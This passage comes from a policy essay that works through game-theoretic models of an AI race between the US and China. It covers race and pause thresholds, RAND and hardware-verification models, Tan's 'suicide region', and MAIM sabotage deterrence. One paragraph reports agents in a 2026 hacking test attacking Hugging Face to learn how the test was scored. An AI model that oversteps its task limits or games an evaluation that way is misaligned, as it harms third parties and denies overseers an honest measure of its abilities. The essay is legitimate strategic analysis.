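With these numbers, winning is worth less than having no race once d exceeds 44 percent. A rival's victory becomes worse as d rises only because D is larger than L. A government that thought subjection was as bad as an AI catastrophe would fear a rival's victory equally at any value of d.

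The rise from 80 to 90 adds little to the motive for attack, because L was already large. The effect is much stronger if L is small, as Fearon expects for a nuclear power. Suppose L is 8, the rival has a 50% chance of building superintelligence, and the attacker would lose 10 by attacking.

| d | What a rival's victory costs | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | None |
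| 0.2 | 26.4 | Above 76% |
| 0.5 | 54 | Above 37% |

Nuclear weapons may protect a state from its rival's army, but they cannot deter an AI that the rival no longer controls. A state could therefore have reason to attack even if the winner's advantage would be modest, and so could countries outside the race. However, an attack removes the danger only if nobody, including the attacker, builds the same AI later.

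The most powerful AI may also be the hardest to control. If G and L rose from 80 to 200 and d rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of winning would fall by more than half, to 20, while the harm from a rival's victory would rise from 84 to 140.

### When two rivals would both pause

Edward Roussel and colleagues ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a loss of control would have to be before two states stopped racing out of self-interest. Each state either races or pauses. The model has five variables:

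- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead affects who wins.
- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

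In the model's logistic form, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) when both states make the same choice. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

For two level states in a winner-take-all race, the calculation runs as follows.

1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and expects 0.5.
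2. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. It then expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C.
3. Racing is no longer worthwhile once C reaches about 1.59.

So if losing is worth 0 and winning 1, a catastrophe must be worth −1.59 or less for a mutual pause to hold. The general condition for a state to pause when its rival does is

C ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−B))P − 1

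where P is the other side's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The table applies this to two level states.

| Case | Smallest C at which a mutual pause can hold |
|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.59 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.81 |
| W below about 0.39 | Below 0 |
| W = 1, with σ doubled to 0.2 | 0.76 |
| W = 1, with a 5% risk from racing | 2.93 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. When W is below 0.39, both states would hold back even if a catastrophe left them no worse off than the loser of a winner-take-all race.

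C must be far higher to make a state pause while its rival races. The racing rival will probably win, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent. The condition is C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(e^B − 1)P − 1, and the threshold is 8.9 for evenly matched rivals. The two conditions divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table shows where each occurs when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| World | What the states do | C if they are level | C if the gap is 0.2 |
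|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.59 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.56 |

At a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both race or both pause. It gains so little from speed that it will pause whenever the laggard does, whatever the value of C. If the laggard races, the leader pauses once C reaches 1.35. The laggard will pause alongside the leader only if C is at least 3.56, and will pause while the leader races only if C is at least 16.4. A leader that pauses out of caution may therefore give its rival a better chance of winning, and a government worried about subversion would see that as a reason not to pause.

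The model makes a pause look easier than it would be because it treats pausing as removing all risk, even though one of the two states still builds superintelligence and takes the prize. If development during a pause carried a 5 percent risk, the threshold for level rivals would rise from 1.59 to 2.0. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as partly uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one state always builds it, so σ measures only how much luck affects which one does.

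The paper's 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

### The RAND models

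Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND use a simpler model, in which two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. One of them always builds AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

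If a country accelerates and its rival does not, its expected payoff rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost of accelerating. If x is 0.2 and the difference between coming first and second, A − B, is 160, the payoff rises by 0.3 × 160 = 48.

If c is less than 48, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is more than 48, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. Both countries accelerating remains a possible outcome however large c is, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates suffers the full harm anyway.

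Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because a careful state in their model may still win, and no catastrophe follows if it does. A state that pauses alone therefore reduces the danger a little, which is worthwhile if C is large enough. The RAND assumption would be closer to the truth if a rival's reckless experiments could cause a disaster even when the rival lost.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon also let the race run over many rounds. Each round ends without AGI with probability p, and in the meantime the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose each country commits to one pace for the whole race and c is 20, so that accelerating would be tempting in a single round.

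If p is 0.9, mutual restraint can still hold if the normal pace earns at least 3.1 more per round than accelerating alone would (28 × 0.1/0.9). If p is 0.5, the difference must be at least 28. Ordinary returns matter more when p is higher, meaning AGI is more distant. This helps restraint only if accelerating lowers those returns, and a company that releases better products sooner may earn more.

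Two countries could also agree to hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, this works as long as each gains more when both hold back than when both accelerate. But the threat of permanent acceleration is useless if neither can tell when the other has cheated, so Abraham, Kavner and Moon stress verification.

In a model by Root, also writing for RAND, the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the basic version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. In the Abraham model, where the countries compete only on speed, repeated play can instead ease the rivalry.

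Root finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation. In the double-effect model, the danger also gives each side more reason to sabotage the other until they agree to stop. Cooperation is valuable partly because it removes that reason, but a state that doubted the agreement would still have reason to sabotage its rival.

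### An agreement enforced by chips

The model of cheating in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* comes from Onni Aarne and James Petrie, who propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries how the chip had been used, or block uses that an agreement forbids.

With the agreement worth 1 to each side, and defeat and catastrophe both worth 0, neither side gains by cheating if

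U × (1 − d) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If U is 1.5 and d is 0.1, a state would need more than a 74 percent chance of winning before it cheated. If U is 2, it would need only 56 percent. Raising d to one in three brings the figure back up to 75 percent.

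Aarne and Petrie also say that cheating is never worthwhile if d is greater than 1/U, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the threshold is a 33 percent risk rather than 67 percent.

The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe works in the other direction, making cheating look less attractive. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3, a state with U at 1.5 and d at 0.1 would cheat once its chance of winning passed 68 percent, instead of 74 percent.

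The agreement's design affects w. If the chips only report violations, w stays near 50 percent, but each side still has unrestricted computing power, so a race could be sudden and very dangerous. If the chips block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block could pull far ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

A state with a large lead may not want to join the agreement. With an 80 percent chance of winning, U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, it expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make up the difference. If d were 0.2, the leader would expect 0.96 from racing and would join without concessions.

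These models disagree partly because they treat the danger differently.

| Model | When the danger arises | What a greater danger does |
|---|---|---|
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | When the winner has raced | Makes a mutual pause possible, then makes it the only stable outcome |
| Abraham, Kavner and Moon | When either country accelerates | Makes mutual restraint possible, but mutual acceleration remains stable |
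| Aarne and Petrie | When cheating starts a race | Makes cheating less attractive |

### Why shared danger may not slow a race

In all three models, a large enough danger can hold states back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger does not restrain them once a race is under way, because the winner keeps the benefits of AGI to itself while a catastrophe harms everyone. If a rival is about to deploy AGI, a state that waits faces the same danger without any chance of the prize.

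Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10 and carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state, D | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result of letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |

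The loss from catastrophe appears in both results and cancels out. When D is 500, a state expects to lose by deploying AGI but deploys it anyway because it would lose more by waiting.

In Tan's formulas, a state in this position would deploy AGI as soon as it was worth more than 12.5 to the winner. Without a rival, it would wait until AGI was worth 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". The region grows as D rises, because a worse catastrophe raises the second value but not the first.

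The double-effect model also has this feature. The gap between what a state expects from winning and from losing is (1 − d)(G + L), which does not contain D. It equals 160, 128 and 80 at the three values of d in the first table. The risk of losing control therefore reduces V only by making a usable prize less likely. V stays above zero unless disaster is certain, however large D is.

The danger can even speed up a race. In *The Suicide Region*, an earlier version of the paper, Tan (2025) considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the state puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent when it deploys first and 40 percent when its rival does, and D is 500, its expected loss from catastrophe is 100 in the first case and 200 in the second. This difference raises its advantage from deploying first from 70 to 170, and the advantage grows with D. Tan finds this reasoning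 in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has presented his own company as a safer builder of AGI than its competitors.

Tan therefore expects "warning shots", accidents that are serious but not fatal to humanity, to have little effect. An accident that convinced both sides that D was higher would not change their advantage from deploying first, and one that a state blamed on its rival's carelessness would increase that state's advantage. An accident could still help if it led governments to change who bears the losses from a disaster or who shares in the gains.

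Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so the damage from nuclear war counts only against attacking. In the AGI race, waiting does not provide that safety because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway. This is the weakest assumption in the argument. If both states might hold back for another year of safety research, waiting could avoid the catastrophe, so D no longer cancels out.

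The model also omits sabotage. A state that expects to lose 100 if its rival deploys AGI, and 30 if it deploys first, would do better if nobody deployed. The loss from catastrophe cancels out when a state chooses between leading and following, but it still matters when the state decides whether to stop its rival. Tan's conditions would therefore give states a strong reason to attack each other's projects as well as to hurry their own.

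### Whether the rivals need trust

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies to the claim that states must race whatever the danger. It quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. He says a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but making a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that refrained from making one would have no way to retaliate.

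The post compares winning with a world in which neither side builds superintelligence. A state has no reason to race alone if (1 − d)G is less than dD, where d is the chance of catastrophe, G is the gain from winning, and D is the harm from catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, d must be above 50 percent, as Ash says. If it is 9 times as bad, d must be above 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1 percent.

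Above this threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, or what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each state would then keep to a mutual pause without enforcement if it were sure the other would too.

How sure each side must be that its rival will hold back depends on the danger. Suppose the rivals are equally likely to win if both race, and a lone racer always wins. For holding back to be as good as racing, the chance that the rival will hold back must be at least (1 − d)G / (dD). The table uses G = L = 80.

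| d | D | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | No likelihood is enough |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 32% |

Tan's conclusion holds when the rival is certain to race, since a state then does better by racing at any d below 1, while the post's holds when the rival might pause. A greater danger reduces how much each state must trust the other before it will pause, but it cannot produce a pause if each is already certain the other will race. Inspections could therefore matter more than further warnings about the danger, as the post also concludes.

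The post's comparison between doom and winning is easy to dispute. One reader replied that a leader who hoped superintelligence would let him live almost forever might value winning as much as he feared disaster. The author expects governments to give such hopes little weight. In another reply, the author points out that if the loser's AI could also escape control, a pause might become the better choice whatever the rival did.

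### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed governments' estimates

States act on what they believe about d and D. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023. They cite Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend has not been consistent. Creating a safety institute is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

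The incidents of 2026 gave governments more direct evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes one of them. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test was scored. This was a failure of control, but a far less serious one than a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

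One such event might reasonably change a government's estimate of d only a little. If the government put d at 10 percent and thought the attack twice as likely in a world where superintelligence would escape control, its estimate should rise to about 18 percent. With the numbers in the first table, winning would then be worth 47 instead of 62, and the loss from a rival's victory would be 84 instead of 82, so the government would still want to win. Three independent incidents, each equally strong evidence, would raise its estimate from 10 to 47 percent, just above the level at which having no race is better than winning.

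The two governments' public responses do not show how far they have revised their estimates. The new channel for AI incidents could be a response to d, or only to the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, according to the LessWrong post, which draws no firm conclusion from the remark.

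An incident can also affect the two governments differently. A failure at an American company suggests to Beijing that American projects are riskier than it thought, which increases what China expects to lose if the United States wins. China might conclude that its own AI would be equally hard to control, and so have less reason to race. If it blamed American carelessness instead, it would have more reason to race and to sabotage American projects.

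## Deterrence by threatened sabotage and its dependence on the prize

A state that fears its rival's superintelligence might try to stop the rival's project instead of trying to finish first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this fear could keep the peace. If China and the United States each expect the other to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone, neither has much reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

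A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, when it has little left to lose, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a rival that has done nothing yet except train an AI model. The rival will believe the threat only if the attack would be worthwhile for the state making it, so the attack rule, q × r × L > K, must hold.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

Each superpower would watch the other's AI projects and respond to a dangerous one in steps. It would begin with espionage, then covertly disrupt the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers or their power supply, and destroy the data centers with missiles only as a last resort. It might also threaten a wider conflict. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to stop.

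Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence by threatened sabotage would arise without a treaty and was already emerging in 2025. They give two main reasons. A rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states because the rival could either dominate them or lose control of its AI. Big AI projects are also hard to hide and easy to damage.

They do not think the default would be safe without further work, and ask for several things:

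- Each side should understand the other's ladder, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- States should improve their means of cyberattack, so that they can stop a project without missiles.
- Companies should build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Governments should be able to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services, ideally through inspections. They expect the threat of sabotage to help persuade rivals to accept these.
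- Governments should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, which might not respond to threats.

### Whether a middle range exists

A small prize makes the threat of sabotage hard to believe, because a state would not risk war to deny a rival a modest gain. The threat is also unnecessary, since the rival's victory would do little harm. A very large prize makes the threat easy to believe but gives the rival more reason to defy it. MAIM can therefore work only if the prize is large enough that a state would attack to stop its rival from winning it, but small enough that the rival would back down when threatened.

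An example shows when such a range exists. Suppose one state leads and the other threatens to sabotage it. Compared with no race, the winner would gain half of V and the loser would lose the same amount. If nobody interferes, the leader has a 50 percent chance of a decisive lead. An attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, and each side loses 10 whether or not it works.

1. The follower will attack if 0.8 × 0.5 × V/2 is more than 10, which means that V is more than 50.
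2. The leader will race despite expecting an attack if 0.2 × 0.5 × V/2 is more than 10, which means that V is more than 200.
3. If V is between 50 and 200, the follower's threat is believable and the leader does better by giving way.

When the prize is below 50, the leader can race without being attacked. When it is above 200, the leader races and the follower attacks, which is the conflict that MAIM is meant to prevent. The range between 50 and 200 narrows as attacks become less reliable.

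| Chance an attack works, q | Follower attacks if V is above | Leader races despite an attack if V is above | Where deterrence works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 200 | 50 to 200 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 100 | 67 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | Nowhere |
| 0.2 | 200 | 50 | Nowhere |

The range exists only if q/(1 − q) is greater than the attacker's cost divided by the target's. When the costs are equal, an attack must be more likely to work than to fail. Equal costs are a reasonable first guess for two nuclear powers, because the main cost to both is the risk of nuclear war. But a leader that convincingly promised severe retaliation could raise the attacker's cost. If that cost were 40, the range would disappear even with q at 0.8.

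The leader can also narrow the range of V in which deterrence works by protecting its project. Suppose it can spend 10 on defenses that reduce q from 0.8 to 0.4. If V is below 100, the follower will no longer attack, and the leader can race safely. If V is above about 133, the leader does better by racing even though the follower will attack. Deterrence then works only when V is between 100 and about 133. But if the leader starts to build defenses, for example by burying its data centers, the follower may attack before the work is finished.

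Fear of losing control of the AI has the opposite effect. Suppose both sides think there is a 20 percent chance that the winner would lose control, and that each side would then lose 100. With the original figures, the follower will attack if V is above 12.5, because it fears an accident as well as defeat. The leader will defy the threat only if V is above 300, because the risk makes winning worth less to it. This is the strongest case for MAIM, but it requires the leader to believe in the danger. If only the follower believes in it, the upper limit stays at 200.

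Deterrence can still fail inside the range if the two governments see the prize differently. A leader that regards AI as a contest for market share may not realize that its rival fears for its own survival. It would then dismiss a threat that the rival intends to carry out.

### Keeping AI projects exposed

MAIM requires governments to leave their most important AI projects open to attack. In his analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney writes that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race should favor remote data centers and should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, level 5. Rivals could then see more of what a project was doing and stop it by cyberattack instead of with missiles. He adds that such a government should want China to worry more about superintelligence, and should prepare war plans in case leaders suddenly decide to stop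 a rival.

A government that prefers the race should do nearly the reverse. Delaney suggests protecting its data centers in advance, spreading training across many sites, threatening severe retaliation, and trying to convince China that the government does not plan to crush it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defenses so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. But each side could see the other building missile defenses, whereas a company can improve its cybersecurity without any outward sign. The superpowers also kept their own means of retaliation safe, for example on submarines.

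That protection may be harder to arrange for AI. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a victim might see an attack as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended. If armed forces come to depend on the same data centers that train new models, an attack meant to stop training could look like the start of a disarming strike. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, as the gunslingers do.

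Companies need security for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. A company might manage defenses that stop a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency. But better AI could make gangs as skilled as today's agencies, and a company that responded by raising its defenses would also make it harder for states to carry out the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

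Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers showed that such facilities are vulnerable today, and the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy expects the largest new ones to become high-value targets. Frelinger and Mueller want to remove this weakness, and propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three premises and gives his own probability for each. He considers the case in which the United States leads, but thinks the same reasoning could apply with the roles reversed. Russia might have even more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it cannot compete in AI as China can.

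The first premise is that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence, with the Communist Party overthrown or the country no longer a great power. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 70 percent. He expects China to watch American progress closely, and thinks American AI would probably take months or years to pull far ahead, long enough for China to notice. But even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese warhead, and Chinese officials may be slow to accept speculative forecasts of American dominance.

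The second premise is that China will act on this expectation. Delaney gives it a probability of about 60 percent, counting it as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The possible attacks range from cyber operations and deniable sabotage to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and he thinks the more extreme ones are much less likely. China has reason to act because the United States could break any promise it makes today once nobody could punish it for doing so.

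China might also have less to fear than the premise implies. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state win any confrontation, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win while giving up almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it might leave China alone, because in a confrontation it would divert resources from its own rapid growth and forgo the gains from trade.

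The last premise, also rated about 60 percent likely, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also agree to limit its own AI in return, which would make it easier for the United States to stop. But American hawks might see a compromise as surrender, or the government might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

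Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not delay the American project by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays the project and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
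| China delays the project and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these estimates, if China attacked, there would be a 40 percent chance that the United States would refuse to give way. Refusal would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, but it would leave two nuclear powers in direct conflict.

### Whether the premises are independent

Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication does not require this, because each figure after the first is the probability that a premise is true if the earlier ones are. The result can be wrong if someone estimates each figure separately, without assuming that the earlier premises are true.

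Delaney himself points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the American government is cautious and would back down, and a 40 percent chance that it is not. China can partly tell which, so it attacks 80 percent of the time if the government is cautious and 30 percent of the time if not. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall, but the government is cautious in 80 percent of the cases where it attacks. The overall figure becomes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent.

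The size of the prize creates a link in the other direction, because a larger prize makes China more likely to attack and the United States less likely to back down. Suppose there is an even chance that both governments see the prize as enormous. If they do, China attacks 80 percent of the time and the United States backs down 40 percent of the time. If they don't, China attacks 40 percent of the time and the United States backs down 80 percent of the time. Each still averages 60 percent, but the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down falls from 36 to 32 percent, which makes the overall figure about 22 percent.

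Together, the two links don't change the total much, because they partly offset each other. A bigger problem is that Delaney's 25 percent leaves out some of the cases in which deterrence succeeds. If the threat of sabotage worked perfectly, the United States would never start a race and China would never have to attack. This would be the best outcome for MAIM, but the second premise would be false, because there would be no attack to cause a delay. Delaney recognizes that the United States might avoid a visible race if it expected to be attacked and to back down.

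He also asks whether MAIM would be desirable if it worked. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without more time, and how much worse an American-dominated future would be than one shared with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a real risk of war to get that pause.

### Objections and replies

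Critics of MAIM include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Peter Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote a reply. In his analysis, Delaney draws on critiques from the three organizations and on the reply, pairs many objections with answers, and adds points of his own.

**A red line can deter even when it is unclear.** A nuclear attack is a single event, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and even the point at which AI starts to improve itself is blurred. The United States could add computing power in small steps, none of them large enough to provoke China. Uncertainty about the line can still make a state more careful, as it does Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. A state that begins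 with small acts of sabotage also shows its rival where the line is.

The comparison with Russian aircraft is imperfect because Russia knows where the NATO border is, even if it does not know how NATO will respond, while in AI nobody knows where the equivalent line is. Small steps would still fail against a government that looked at the total danger. With q at 0.8, L at 80 and K at 10, China does better by attacking than by waiting once the chance of a decisive American lead passes about 16 percent. If that chance started at zero and rose by two points a month, no single month's increase would look alarming, but China would have reason to attack in the eighth month.

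**China would fear escalation.** Missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside what governments now accept, and no two nuclear powers have fought a major war with each other. Delaney replies that strategic ideas can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, and that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal. His reply is strongest for attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder, which are also the least likely to stop a determined rival. q and K both rise as a state climbs the ladder, so MAIM needs a step where q is high enough and K is not too high.

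Sabotage might not stop the project, because the United States could move its training underground or spread it across many sites. Defenders of MAIM answer that computing power is still concentrated and that moving it would take years, during which China might catch up. China might also corrupt an American model, or just claim to have done so. The Americans could then hesitate to put the model to military use, which is what would give them a decisive advantage.

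Even a successful attack may only delay a rival's project. If a decisive American lead has a 50 percent chance of happening and would mean a loss of 80 for China, China's expected loss is 40. If each attack delays the project by a year and means a loss of 10 for China, four attacks would bring China's losses to 40, as much as they were meant to prevent. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a way to force negotiations than as a way to stop the project permanently. Any agreement would need verification, as Delaney stresses, because a state that could not check on its rival would be tempted to break it first.

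If China can stay close behind by stealing American models, it has nothing to fear and no reason to threaten sabotage. But China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same models. This dispute is about the size of the prize. Tighter American security would strengthen China's motive to attack, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but would also make a cyberattack less likely to work.

### The Stokes report

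The idea of attacking AI projects reached a wider public in 2026. On August 27, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect rivalry between China and the United States.

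His view of the prize is fairly modest. A country that built AGI would not automatically dominate others, he writes, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and sometimes this might not work. He describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance:

- faster economic growth
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
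- political effects further downstream

He thinks AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

Stokes makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run an exercise exploring when and how American officials might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to track the inputs to AGI, to open diplomatic channels with China about it, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine is to attack China. Stokes also warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or visible event. Critics of MAIM raise the same difficulty about red lines.

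The passages that caused the controversy describe the options of a "laggard state" facing a rival with AGI. According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the last and most dangerous option. These options resemble the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

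Press coverage presented these options as advice. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* changed the "could" in Wilkins's account of the sabotage passage to "should". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, described the idea as a proposal, with a note that such entries are not the OECD's official views.

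The coverage had some basis, since the *South China Morning Post* had reported his advice to prepare for possible strikes. Planning for an attack is different from recommending one, because governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid. But a Chinese official may see little difference, especially one who already thinks the United States wants to hold China back.

In Stokes's view, AGI would not automatically make China dominant. If he is right, the American loss, L, is probably too small under the attack rule to justify bombing a nuclear power. Strikes, the option that made the headlines, would make sense only if he is wrong, and an exercise could help officials estimate how much more AGI would have to help China than he expects.

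*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, calls a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers "extremely reckless" in its headline. The article's summary reports criticism that the proposal uses a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure and pushes technological competition toward a shooting war.

The state-run Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It noted that CNAS has long advised the American government, and it warned that the idea could become official policy. It promised that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed but did not say what China would do. It also called for open international cooperation on AI.

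An editorial in a state newspaper shows what Beijing wants readers to hear, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese military plans to do. A government preparing to sabotage American projects would have no reason to admit it. Still, the reaction is relevant to the condition that each side understand the other's escalation ladder. Global Times treated even a discussion of strikes as an outrage, rather than as a move in a system of mutual deterrence in which China could also strike American data centers. TechRadar did ask whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself.

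## What simulations and recent events show

Governments have argued about sabotaging AI projects far more than they are known to have tried it, so there is little direct evidence about what would lead one to attack. Researchers have instead used role-playing exercises and laboratory games, and some real incidents occurred in 2026. To separate the effect of the prize's size from that of the ease of attack, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other constant. Root added "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes to his model separately, but the model's results follow from its assumptions, and real people may behave differently.

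### Role-playing exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about possible AI futures. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the reflections of facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that races made the games unstable and that players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe.

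Some games ended in what the facilitators call "winners take all" outcomes. In "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked the front-runner, which the facilitators connect to the belief that the front-runner was about to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, these runners-up behaved much as the attack rule predicts for a laggard that expects to lose badly.

However, the designers wrote the victory conditions, so the rules partly determined how much winning was worth. Nobody ran the game with a smaller prize or better-protected projects to see whether the attacks stopped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also rely on facilitators' observations, and "quite a few" is too vague to compare with the rate in another game.

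A controlled experiment that varied the size of the prize would need many more than 43 games. If the 43 games were split evenly between a large prize and a small one, and the small prize cut the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 percent, the difference would still fail the usual test of statistical significance more often than not.

RAND has run a larger series, the "Day After AGI" exercises. Each two-hour exercise presents participants with a crisis on the way to AGI. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders playing for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours. That is about 13 players per run.

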